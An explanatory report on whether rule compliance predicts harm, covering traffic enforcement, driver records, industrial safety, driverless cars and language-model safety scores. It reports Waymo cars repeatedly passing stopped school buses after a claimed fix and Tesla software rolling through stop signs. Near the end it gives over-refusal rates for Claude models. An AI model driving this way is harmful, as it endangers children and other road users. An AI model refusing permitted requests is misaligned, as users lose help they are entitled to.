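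Enforcement can also raise compliance mainly by preventing the less dangerous violations. Most drivers who run a red light do so just after it changes, before the cross traffic has started moving, according to research that Gallagher and Fisher cite. A driver who enters several seconds later is far more likely to hit someone. That driver may not have noticed the light, in which case a fine does little to deter them.

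If cameras prevented the same proportion of safe and dangerous violations, a 67% fall in red-light running would reduce the resulting crashes by about 67%. Ko and colleagues found a 37% reduction in Houston, and Cohn and colleagues' combined estimate is 18% once they exclude one outlying study. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different places, but the gap is large. Similarly, Arizona's phone law reduced calls, during which drivers can still watch the road, but not typing and scrolling, which make them look away.

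Finally, drivers may comply only where they expect to be watched. In South Australia, new phone-detection cameras initially caught 1,300 drivers a day. By the end of a three-month period of warning letters, they were catching about 350, according to the Premier of South Australia's *Mobile phone use by drivers down with new cameras*. After six months of fines, the number was below 200. But the cameras cover only five high-risk locations. Drivers who put their phones down there might pick them up again a kilometre later, and the cameras would still record the same drop.

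New South Wales makes this harder by moving towards enforcement that drivers can't predict. *World First Bidirectional Enforcement in New South Wales* (2026), by Acusensus, which makes the cameras, reports that illegal phone use has fallen by 93% over seven years, to one fine for every 1,200 vehicles checked. It gives no crash figures, so we don't know how much harm the fall in phone use prevented.

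### Evidence that enforcement saves lives

The best counter-evidence comes from cities that turned red-light cameras on or off. Hu and Cicchino's *Effects of turning on and off red light cameras on fatal crashes* (2017) compared 57 large American cities that introduced cameras with 33 that didn't. In the cities with cameras, the rate of fatal crashes caused by red-light running was 21% lower than expected, and the rate of all fatal crashes at traffic signals was 14% lower. In 14 cities that switched their cameras off between 2010 and 2014, the two rates were 30% and 16% higher than expected. IIHS's *Turning off red light cameras costs lives, new research shows* (2016) estimates that cameras in 79 cities had saved nearly 1,300 lives by 2014.

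These results could hold even if the total number of crashes stayed the same, because cameras could prevent a few deadly collisions and cause a similar number of minor ones. The Houston study couldn't have detected this, because the 66 junctions had only about two deaths a year, both with the cameras and afterwards. Hu and Cicchino's study also covers whole cities, so it includes any effect on junctions without cameras.

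However, the result for switching cameras off depends on which cities are included. Five other cities had turned their cameras off between 2005 and 2008. Hu and Cicchino excluded them from the main analysis because the recession that followed could have distorted the results, which is a reasonable concern. With all 19 cities, the increases were 18% and 8%, and neither was statistically significant.

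The size of the effect is also surprising. Before Houston installed the cameras, it had about 231 traffic deaths a year. If only about two of those typically happened at the junctions that got cameras, the cameras could have noticeably changed the citywide total only by making drivers more careful at other junctions. Red-light-running crashes rose near Houston's former camera junctions, which suggests that cameras may have this wider effect, but the federal researchers found only weak signs of it in the seven areas they studied.

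Australian results are even more favourable. Transport for NSW reports that crashes causing death or injury fell by 43% to 59% across three types of enforcement camera. Regression to the mean could explain part of reductions this large, but even half of the smallest one would exceed any benefit reliably shown for a ban on hand-held phones.

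## Do those who break more rules have more accidents?

Drivers who break more rules have more accidents on average, but the link is too weak to show which drivers will crash. It is much more useful for predicting how many accidents a large group will have.

### What drivers report about themselves

Psychologists often measure rule-breaking with the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire, which dates from the late 1980s. It asks drivers how often they commit violations, which are deliberate, and errors, such as misjudging a gap. In many studies, researchers also ask the same drivers how many accidents they have had.

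De Winter and Dodou pooled these studies in 2010, and *A quarter of a century of the DBQ* (de Winter, Dodou and Stanton, 2015) updated the results. The correlation with reported accidents was .13 for violations, based on 57,480 people, and .09 for errors. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect positive one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that one measure accounts for in the other, so reported violations account for about 1.7% of the variation in reported accidents.

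Anders af Wåhlberg, a Swedish traffic researcher, argues that even this may be mostly an artefact, because the same person reports both. Someone who forgets minor scrapes may also forget violations, and someone who wants to look good may leave out both. In *The Manchester Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as predictor of road traffic accidents* (2011), af Wåhlberg, Dorn and Kline therefore compared questionnaire answers with crashes in state and company records. In their four samples, the correlations for violations ranged from −.01 to .10. De Winter and colleagues added three samples from other teams and calculated an average correlation of .04.

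But accidents are rare enough to keep any such correlation low. De Winter and colleagues simulated five million drivers, most with a low risk of accidents and a few with a high one. Even if researchers knew each driver's exact risk, its correlation with the number of accidents would be only

√(m / (m + 1))

where m is the average number of accidents per driver. Drivers typically report about 0.5 accidents over three years, which gives a maximum of .58. Official records typically contain about 0.16, which lowers the maximum to .37.

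That difference alone would reduce a correlation of .13 to about .08. The average of .04 comes from fewer than 1,800 people, so its margin of error is roughly ±.06, a range that includes .08. The comparison with official records therefore can't show how much of the original .13 is an artefact.

Af Wåhlberg, Barraclough and Freeman (2015), in *The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as accident predictor*, reanalysed the published studies and estimated that the true correlation between reported violations and accidents is below .07. They found that it shrinks when researchers account for how much people drive. But the questionnaire seems to measure real behaviour. Reported violations correlate at .24 with speeds researchers recorded on roads or in simulators, and poor memory for accidents can't explain that correlation.

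### Recorded offences

Barraclough, af Wåhlberg and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Crashes Using Traffic Offences*, collected 99 studies that compared crashes with traffic offences instead of questionnaire scores. The average correlation was .18, over about three years. In places with both types of data, the correlation was higher when drivers reported their own offences and crashes:

| Place | Self-reports | Official records |
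|---|---|---|
| Canada | .29 | .11 |
| Australia and New Zealand | .14 | .03 |
| United States | .26 | .21 |

Official records also contain fewer crashes than self-reports because they miss many minor ones, so the difference between the two correlations may be weaker evidence for af Wåhlberg's objection than it looks. When Barraclough and colleagues estimated what each correlation would be with an average of one crash per driver, the difference nearly vanished (.26 for self-reports and .25 for records). That estimate is uncertain because the samples from official records averaged only 0.38 crashes per driver. They still concluded that offences are a poor stand-in for crashes.

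California driver records show what a weak correlation between citations and accidents means in practice. *An Inventory of California Driver Accident Risk Factors* (Gebers, 2003) counted the traffic citations that about 185,000 randomly selected drivers received from 1993 to 1995, then their accidents over the next three years.

| Citations, 1993–95 | Drivers | Accidents per 100 drivers, 1996–98 | Drivers with no accident, 1996–98 |
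|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 124,136 | 12.6 | 89% |
| 1 | 37,526 | 17.8 | 84% |
| 2 | 13,446 | 22.3 | 81% |
| 4 | 2,293 | 27.4 | 77% |
| 6 or more | 1,095 | 30.7 | 75% |

Drivers with six or more citations had 2.4 times as many accidents as those with none, but the correlation between citations and accidents across all drivers was only .096. An insurer could expect about 3,070 accidents in three years from 10,000 drivers with six or more citations, compared with 1,260 from 10,000 drivers with none. That difference easily justifies a higher premium, but a prediction that a particular driver in the first group would have an accident would be wrong three times out of four.

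Most accidents involve drivers with good records, because there are so many of these drivers. Drivers with no citations accounted for about 56% of the later accidents. Drivers with four or more citations accounted for less than 5%, so taking all of them off the road would have prevented few accidents.

More information about each driver improves predictions only a little. In *Using Traffic Conviction Correlates to Identify High Accident-Risk Drivers*, Gebers and Peck (2000) used earlier citations and accidents, age, sex and other facts to flag 10,219 of 76,737 drivers as likely to have an accident in the next three years. Of those, 23% did, compared with 13% of all drivers. The method missed 7,897 other drivers who had accidents.

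None of this shows that the violations caused the accidents. People who drive more have more chances to get a ticket and to crash, and the California figures don't adjust for mileage. But mileage probably isn't the whole explanation. Drivers with four or more citations had 2.3 times as many accidents overall as those with none, but 3.6 times as many in which the police considered them at least partly responsible. If mileage were the only difference, the two ratios should be about the same.

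Drivers' past citations predicted their later accidents slightly better than their past accidents did (.096 versus .074). Accidents are rarer than citations and depend more on luck, so a driver's accident record contains less information about their risk. A record of violations can therefore predict future harm better than a record of past harm, though both are weak predictors.

Drivers convicted of a serious offence such as drunk driving had only 11% more accidents than drivers with no such conviction. Gebers suggests that penalties such as jail and licence suspension reduced these drivers' later risk. Even a dangerous violation may stop predicting harm once authorities act on it.

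### The safest drivers comply first

When a new law raises compliance, the safety benefit depends partly on which drivers change their behaviour. The traffic researcher Leonard Evans used the term "selective recruitment" for the tendency of safer drivers to start wearing seat belts before riskier ones.

Science Serving Society's *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* (1991), a chapter from a book by Evans, draws on seven comparisons of belted and unbelted drivers. For some, researchers in Michigan photographed passing cars, noted whether the driver wore a belt, and used the number plate to look up the driver's record. At the time, only 14% of drivers wore belts. Across the seven comparisons, unbelted drivers had 28% to 86% more crashes or violations than belted drivers, and 53% more on average.

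This could make a belt law less effective, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 50 of 100 drivers wear belts, that a belt cuts the risk of death by 40%, and that all drivers are equally likely to crash. If an unbelted driver has a risk of 1, the total risk is 50 × 0.6 + 50 = 80. If belt use rises to 80%, the total falls to 80 × 0.6 + 20 = 68, a drop of 15%.

Now suppose that the 20 drivers who still refuse belts are three times as likely to crash as everyone else. Deaths then fall from 120 to 108, a drop of only 10%. Those 20 drivers account for 60 of the 108 deaths, or 56%. Getting them to wear belts would reduce deaths by another 22%.

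In reality, risk probably rises more gradually. Evans's model ranks drivers from the most to the least willing to wear a belt and assumes that crash risk increases along the way. If a share u of drivers wear belts, the proportion of deaths prevented, compared with no belt use, is

E × u × (1 + ku²) / (1 + k)

E is the reduction in risk from wearing a belt, which Evans put at 41%. The constant k sets how steeply risk rises. Its value, about 0.47, follows from the 53% difference between belted and unbelted drivers. If k were 0, everyone would have the same crash risk. The table shows how many lives each increase in belt use would save out of 100 drivers who would die if nobody wore a belt.

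| Increase in belt use | Lives saved if all drivers have equal crash risk | Lives saved in Evans's model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 50% | 20.5 | 15.6 |
| 50% to 80% | 12.3 | 13.4 |
| 80% to 100% | 8.2 | 12.0 |

In this model, raising belt use from 50% to 80% saves slightly more lives than it would if all drivers had equal risk. Fewer lives are saved than equal risk would predict earlier on, when the safest drivers start wearing belts. For the increase from 50% to 80% to fall short too, the risk would have to be concentrated among the last 20% of drivers, as in the invented example.

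Evans (1987) calculated in *Estimating Fatality Reductions from Increased Safety Belt Use* that selective recruitment changes the expected reduction in deaths by at most 5.3 percentage points in either direction.

American seat belt laws provide a rough test of Evans's model. They typically raised belt use from about 16% to 45%. If all drivers were equally likely to crash, that increase should have reduced deaths among the people covered by 12.7%, whereas Evans's model predicts 9.7%. Four national estimates found reductions of 6% to 9%, so his model is closer than the equal-risk assumption but still overestimates the reduction.

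Evans suspected that the remaining gap came from how researchers measure compliance. Observers count belts in daylight, but people wear them less at night, when fatal crashes are more common. Before the laws, police recorded 5.6% of drivers killed during the day as belted, compared with 3.4% of those killed at night. A compliance rate that is accurate for the hours observed can therefore overstate compliance during the hours when fatal crashes are more common.

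Selective recruitment doesn't happen everywhere. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seatbelt Laws on Seatbelt Use*, Carpenter and Stehr (2007) found that belt laws increased belt use more among American high-school students who drank or drove after drinking. The laws also reduced deaths among young people by about 8%. The evidence on who responded comes from students' own reports of belt use in other people's cars, and the survey missed those who had dropped out of school. Still, the finding is a good reason not to assume that the riskiest people always comply last.

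### Heinrich's triangle

Disasters are much rarer than road accidents, so safety managers often track minor injuries and rule violations and assume that reducing these makes a disaster less likely. This idea owes much to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. People usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many managers have concluded that reducing the accidents at the base will reduce major injuries in proportion.

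In 1969, Frank Bird analysed more than 1.7 million accident reports from 297 companies. For each serious injury, there were about 10 minor injuries and 30 accidents that only damaged property. The ratios differ from Heinrich's, but minor accidents again far outnumbered serious ones.

That pattern is weak evidence that preventing minor accidents prevents serious ones. Most collections of accidents would form a triangle, even if the minor ones were paper cuts and the serious ones were explosions, which have unrelated causes. Heinrich's numbers are also hard to check, because Fred Manuele, a safety consultant who compared the editions of the book, couldn't find the original data. Heinrich also counted any injury reported to an insurer as major, so the top of the triangle includes many injuries that were nowhere near fatal.

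Changes over time are a better test, because a fixed ratio means that minor and serious injuries should fall at the same rate. Manuele cites American workers' compensation data in which the frequency of claims below $2,000 fell 34% between 1999 and 2003, while the frequency of claims above $50,000 fell only 7%.

A mix of hazards could produce this result. A factory might have 100 injuries a year, 95 from hand tools and slips and five from work on high-pressure equipment, with only the high-pressure work ever causing deaths. If better gloves and floors prevent 60 of the 95, the injury rate falls by 60% and the risk of death stays the same.

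The triangle works better within a single hazard. Linda Bellamy analysed about 23,000 serious workplace accidents in the Netherlands and found that the ratio of fatal to non-fatal accidents varied widely between hazards. She concluded that studying less severe accidents can still help to prevent deaths from the same hazard.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting part of BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack, and the resulting vapour cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. Before the explosion, the refinery had a low rate of personal injuries.

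BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to review its five American refineries. The panel's 2007 report distinguished personal safety, which covers accidents such as falls, from process safety, which covers leaks, fires and explosions. BP had improved personal safety considerably, and its managers mistook the lower injury rates for a sign that process safety was also acceptable.

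The panel found that people at all five refineries tolerated serious departures from safe operating practices, so the problem went beyond Texas City. It recommended that BP track process safety separately, using both past incidents and early signs of trouble.

Five years after the Texas City explosion, the Deepwater Horizon, a Transocean rig drilling for BP, exploded and killed 11 people. The rig had gone seven years without an injury that caused anyone to miss work.

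These two disasters show that a good injury record is poor evidence that an explosion is unlikely. They can't show that injury rates and explosions are unrelated, because investigators rarely examine the many sites that have low injury rates and never explode.

Other smaller events at Texas City would have been more informative. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, the same vent system had eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004, six of which released flammable vapour at or near ground level. Operators had also overfilled the tower during most of the earlier start-ups that investigators examined. Tracking compliance with the limit on the tower's liquid level would have given a warning that the injury rate didn't.

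Minor events are most likely to predict major ones when both start the same way and chance determines how badly they end. For example, operators may overfill a tower without causing an explosion, or a driver may go through a light several seconds after it turns red and happen to miss the cross traffic. Preventing minor events like these also removes opportunities for major ones.

Minor harm doesn't reliably predict major harm when the two involve different hazards or safeguards. For example, gloves prevent cuts but don't stop a tower from overflowing. Minor harm can even rise while major harm falls, as when red-light cameras increase rear-end crashes but reduce the more dangerous right-angle ones. A falling count of minor injuries can also mislead if workers stop reporting them, for example because their bonuses depend on the injury rate.

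## What do driverless cars show about obeying rules and avoiding crashes?

Driverless taxis are AI systems that carry passengers on public roads. Their operators must report crashes to the US government, and police, schools and regulators record some of their traffic violations. Waymo's driverless taxis have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but they have also repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing the road.

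### Waymo's crash record

On 24 September 2026, Waymo announced figures for its driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The figures cover 271.3 million miles up to the end of June 2026 and include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% (−79% to −85%) |
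| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% (−77% to −85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% (−85% to −99%) |

These approximate intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but not for uncertainty in the benchmark. The counts are about 183, 80 and 3, and the expected count for the last row is 58.

The benchmark for human drivers comes from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) explains the basic method. The researchers work for Waymo, but their data are public. They include only passenger vehicles, exclude freeways, and divide the number of crashed vehicles by the miles driven. Counting crashes instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe, because the average crash involves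 1.8 vehicles.

Waymo then adjusts the benchmark in two ways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. For injury crashes, it also adds those that nobody reports to the police, which a federal study put at 32% of the total. Without the second adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

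### Independent checks

The best independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of federal reports on 977 crashes and other incidents from 2021 to 2024. Driverless car companies had to report even trivial contact, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each incident, and they included doubtful cases in their count.

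After exclusions, 64 crashes remained in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same urban areas (95% interval 60% to 75%). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own estimate.

The two sources' estimates differ more for individual cities. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Their figure covers the wider urban area and includes only crashes reported to police. Their stricter criteria also lower Waymo's rate there from 0.67 to 0.31. Waymo's reduction in San Francisco is thus 90% by its method and 76% by theirs. Both reductions are large, but the estimate for a single city depends on which area and crashes researchers count.

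The human average is also a fairly low standard, because it includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, cite an estimate that sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers crash at two-thirds of the average rate. Compared with those drivers, the 68% reduction would shrink to about 52%.

Waymo's cars also often have nobody inside to get hurt. They carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California, according to Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analyzed 167 fairly serious crashes involving driverless cars. Someone was injured in 44% of the crashes with a passenger in the driverless car, but in 14% of those without one.

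If every car had carried a passenger, and the 44% applied to all crashes, Waymo's injury rate would be about 1.6 times as high, but still around 70% below the benchmark. Waymo also notes that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes did. Empty cars therefore probably explain some of the reduction in injuries, but not most of it.

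A bigger limitation is that all of these rates describe one company, Waymo. The federal reports don't include mileage, and *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, found that only one operator had published enough data for a rigorous analysis by December 2025. Some safety advocates consider even Waymo's data incomplete, according to *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026). According to Quartz (2026), analysts also object that the cars stick to urban roads mapped in advance.

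### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers were involved in one fatal crash per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced about 1.1 fatal crashes. There were none, but human drivers would also have none over that distance a third of the time.

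At 271 million miles, the expected number rises to about six. If driverless cars had half the human rate, researchers would need around 1.2 billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they had a fifth of the human rate, about 390 million miles would be enough.

The injury figures may not hold for deaths. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues found that fatal crashes are more likely than other police-reported crashes to involve a single vehicle, a pedestrian or cyclist, or a head-on collision. They warn that performance in minor crashes may therefore not predict performance in severe ones, much as a refinery's rate of minor injuries may not predict its risk of explosions.

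There are still reasons to expect fewer deaths. Waymo's injury crashes fell by 97% for single-vehicle crashes and by 93% for crashes with pedestrians. The company also tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. But a simulation by the developer is much weaker evidence than a low death rate on real roads.

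### School buses and a struck child

None of these comparisons shows how much of Waymo's advantage comes from obeying traffic rules. Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit, but having no human driver also removes the risk that the driver is drunk, texting or asleep. A better test would check whether the cars are more likely to hurt someone in situations where they break rules.

In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year, including five times after Waymo said it had updated its software to fix the problem.

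In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars and said that nobody had been hurt. But the Austin district reported more illegal passes after the recall, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious accidents, began its own inquiry in January 2026.

Nobody has published how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus and waited, so we can't calculate a compliance rate or tell whether twenty or so violations are a large share of these encounters.

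We also can infer little about the danger from the lack of injuries. Judging by surveys of bus drivers, American drivers illegally pass school buses millions of times a year, and very few of them hit a child. Even if Waymo's violations were several times as dangerous as a typical driver's, twenty of them would almost certainly have injured nobody.

Waymo's overall record in Austin was good despite the violations. Up to June 2026, its cars there had 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark and no serious-injury crashes, compared with between three and four expected at the benchmark rate. The school bus violations were therefore a poor predictor of Waymo's total injuries in the city. But children getting off buses make up a tiny part of the traffic, so the total could stay low even if the cars were unusually dangerous to them.

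On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child was nine years old and had minor injuries, according to Teoh and colleagues. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. NHTSA said that the child had run into the road from behind a double-parked car while parents were dropping off pupils. Waymo said that its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Based on its own model, the company also said that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

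It is hard to argue that the school bus violations predicted this crash, since no stopped bus was involved and the car may not have broken any specific traffic rule. NHTSA asked whether the car had been cautious enough for a street outside a school at drop-off time. The violations would have been a useful warning if Waymo's software generally underestimates how unpredictable children are, because that could have caused both problems. But if the software only misread the signals on buses, the violations wouldn't have helped predict how it would respond to a child running out from behind a car. One crash isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

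I think the violations still justified a recall. When a human driver illegally passes a school bus, that is mostly evidence about that one driver. Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so an error repeated in Austin is likely to recur wherever they encounter school buses, and they will encounter more of them as the fleet grows.

### Tickets and notices of noncompliance

Traffic tickets are a less useful record of violations. San Francisco gave Waymo 589 parking tickets in 2024, but parked cars rarely cause injuries. Moving violations are more relevant, but until recently police in California couldn't ticket driverless cars for them. When officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they could only tell the company.

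Since July 2026, California law has allowed police to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. These notices are too new to show whether companies that receive more of them also injure more people. To find out, researchers would need each company's mileage and would have to allow for differences in how closely police watch each company's cars.

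### Tesla's rolling stops

NHTSA has also acted against a violation not known to have caused any crashes. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. From October 2020, a test version could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. It did so only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

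After meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in early 2022 and disabled the feature with a software update. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries related to the feature. NHTSA reasoned that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash. American law allows a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, even if no one has been hurt.

Crash statistics do little to support that reasoning, since there is no good evidence that human drivers prevent crashes by stopping fully. Tesla's conditions also ruled out the most obviously dangerous cases.

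However, those conditions worked only if the software could detect everyone. If it failed to detect a child, it would treat the junction as empty. A full stop gives both the software and the supervising driver more time to catch the mistake.

The absence of known crashes was also weak evidence that the feature was safe. If a car makes 100,000 rolling stops without a crash, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, if each of the 54,000 cars made one rolling stop a day, they would have nearly 600 crashes a year. The real number was probably far lower, but NHTSA would have needed data on millions of rolling stops to be confident of that. Requiring a full stop, by contrast, delayed each driver by a few seconds.

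### Do law-abiding cars get hit from behind?

A common objection to strict obedience is that human drivers don't expect it, so a driverless car that stops fully where most people would roll through may be hit from behind. Early crash reports seemed to support this. A 2017 study by Favarò and colleagues, cited by Jang, found that most crashes involving self-driving test cars in California were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car.

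Waymo's latest figures show a similar pattern if we look only at the mix of crashes:

| Injury crashes over 271.3 million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Waymo had about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes as human drivers would have had over the same distance. These crashes still make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% in the human benchmark, because other types of crash fell much further.

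These totals include crashes in which Waymo's car hit the vehicle in front. Teoh and colleagues divided two-vehicle crashes by which vehicle hit the other. Per mile, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit 40% less often. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from a 65% reduction to a 3% increase, which is evidence against the claim that driverless cars get hit more often.

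The researchers worked out who hit whom from descriptions written by the companies. Jang had a language model read similar descriptions and compared its answers with the recorded points of contact. The model identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the contact data showed the automated car hitting another vehicle. Human readers may do better, but the wording of the reports could mislead them too.

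Jang's main estimate uses the contact data. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them. The ratio from Teoh and colleagues is similar, at two to 13.

Jang's ratio can't show whether driverless cars get hit unusually often, because it assumes that the number of times other drivers hit them reflects how much they drive. That assumption fails if the cars brake abruptly. Jang found no sign of this, since driverless cars were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary when hit from behind. But a car that brakes hard may still be moving when the driver behind hits it, so this check could easily miss the problem.

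The rates per mile are better evidence, and they suggest that a cautious car doesn't get hit more often overall. But obeying the rule about stopping may still lead to some crashes, and other drivers might hit Waymo's cars even less often if the cars rolled through empty junctions. To test that, someone would have to compare two versions of the same software that differed only in how strictly they followed the rule.

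### Scoring software on rules and collisions

Developers can make that kind of comparison in simulation. They usually test whether a planner, the part of the software that decides where the car goes and how fast, gets the car to its destination and avoids collisions. Many planners learn by imitating human drivers, who often break rules themselves.

Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, measured how often drivers followed traffic rules, using traffic that Waymo had recorded in six American cities. They gave each vehicle a score between 0 and 1. For speed, they divided the limit by the vehicle's speed, so a driver doing 33 mph in a 30 mph zone would score 0.91, and anyone within the limit scored 1. For following distance, they checked whether drivers stayed three seconds behind the vehicle in front, the recommended gap in the United States.

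| Rule | Average score | Share of drivers fully complying |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 0.967 | over 60% |
| Three-second gap | 0.867 | over 50% |

This score reflects how far a driver exceeds the limit, which a plain compliance rate does not. But the speed figures exclude vehicles travelling below 80% of the limit, so they understate compliance among all drivers. The study also didn't measure crashes, so it can't show whether vehicles with lower scores are more dangerous.

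*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether planners follow rules, using automatic checks for 34 traffic signs and 5,800 test scenes built on maps of real roads in Moscow. A planner passes a scene only if it obeys the sign and reaches its destination. Standard planners passed 2.9% to 9.0% of the time, even though they can do well on the usual measures.

The low scores partly reflect the choice of scenes and the information the planners received, so they don't mean that such software would break the law on nine out of ten trips. The team designed the scenes to elicit violations, for example by making the forbidden road the shortest route. The standard planners also received no explicit information about the rules. When the team added the signs to one planner's input and trained it on examples of compliant driving, its pass rate rose from 5.9% to 72.3%.

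The overall score is also a poor measure of danger because it weights all 29 types of scene equally. Eleven involve routing, such as no-entry signs and banned turns, while only six involve giving way to other vehicles or pedestrians. A planner could raise its score considerably by learning to follow mandatory-direction signs and still fail to stop for people at crosswalks.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, separately tested the driving skills and crash rate of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, using simulation and a test track at the University of Michigan. The system demonstrated six of the 14 skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Both results were bad, but testing one system isn't enough to establish how closely skills and crashes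 are related.

Comparing many planners would help only if they were different enough from one another. Five of the 17 planners in *TrafficSignBench* are versions of one simple car-following model, so a correlation across all of them would rest on fewer than 17 independent cases.

The benchmark could support a better test of whether obeying signs prevents collisions. It includes eight planners, each in a standard version and a version with added constraints that make it obey signs, such as braking before a stop line. If the constrained version of each planner had fewer collisions in the same scenes, that would be good evidence that it does, at least in simulation. The simulated traffic follows a simple model of human driving, though, so real drivers might react differently to a car that obeys every sign.

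## What does a language model's policy compliance score measure?

A policy compliance score depends on how an AI system behaves, which test cases the developer chose, and how strictly the judge graded the answers. In one experiment, researchers applied five grading methods to the same answers, and the share marked as violations ranged from 12% to 97%.

### From a written policy to a percentage

When AI developers release a new model, they often publish a system card describing the tests they ran beforehand. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Fable 5.1, dated September, is a fairly typical example. The next version followed in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

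Anthropic's usage policy lists what people may not do with its models. To test compliance, the company gives a model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, then grades each answer on whether it helped with the requested harm. The harmless response rate is the share of answers that didn't help. Refusals and answers that steer the user towards something safe both count as harmless.

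A second set of prompts covers the same areas with requests that sound sensitive but are fine to answer. The over-refusal rate is the share of these requests that the model declines.

Anthropic reports both rates for the model alone and for the model in its consumer app, Claude.ai. In the app, the model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions before the user's first message.

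| Model | Harmless responses, alone | Harmless responses, in app | Over-refusal, alone | Over-refusal, in app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Fable 5.1 had the lowest harmless response rate of these four models when tested on its own, but it nearly tied for the highest when tested in the app. The same underlying model failed on 5.33% of harmful prompts on its own and 0.47% in the app. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products, such as real-time monitoring, so neither figure describes exactly what customers get.

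A model can score very differently on long conversations than on single requests. Anthropic has an older Claude model play a user who gradually pushes for something harmful, and the tested model passes only if it responds appropriately throughout. On child safety, Fable 5.1 on its own gave harmless answers to 99.9% of single requests but passed only 84% of the conversations (±6 percentage points). These figures don't conflict, because a long conversation gives the model more chances to fail and Anthropic grades it with a different rubric.

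The score also depends on how much help counts as a violation. In Anthropic's new test on influence operations, such as creating networks of fake citizens, a model fails even if it helps with only part of the job. If Anthropic counted only finished work as a violation, the same conversations could produce a higher score.

### How much the judge matters

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the effect of the judge from that of the prompts. They used five safety benchmarks whose harm categories all come from AI companies' usage policies. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, made up of a judge model and its grading instructions. They collected answers from 13 open models and graded every answer with all five scorers.

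The table shows the results for one benchmark's prompts, called ForbiddenQuestions.

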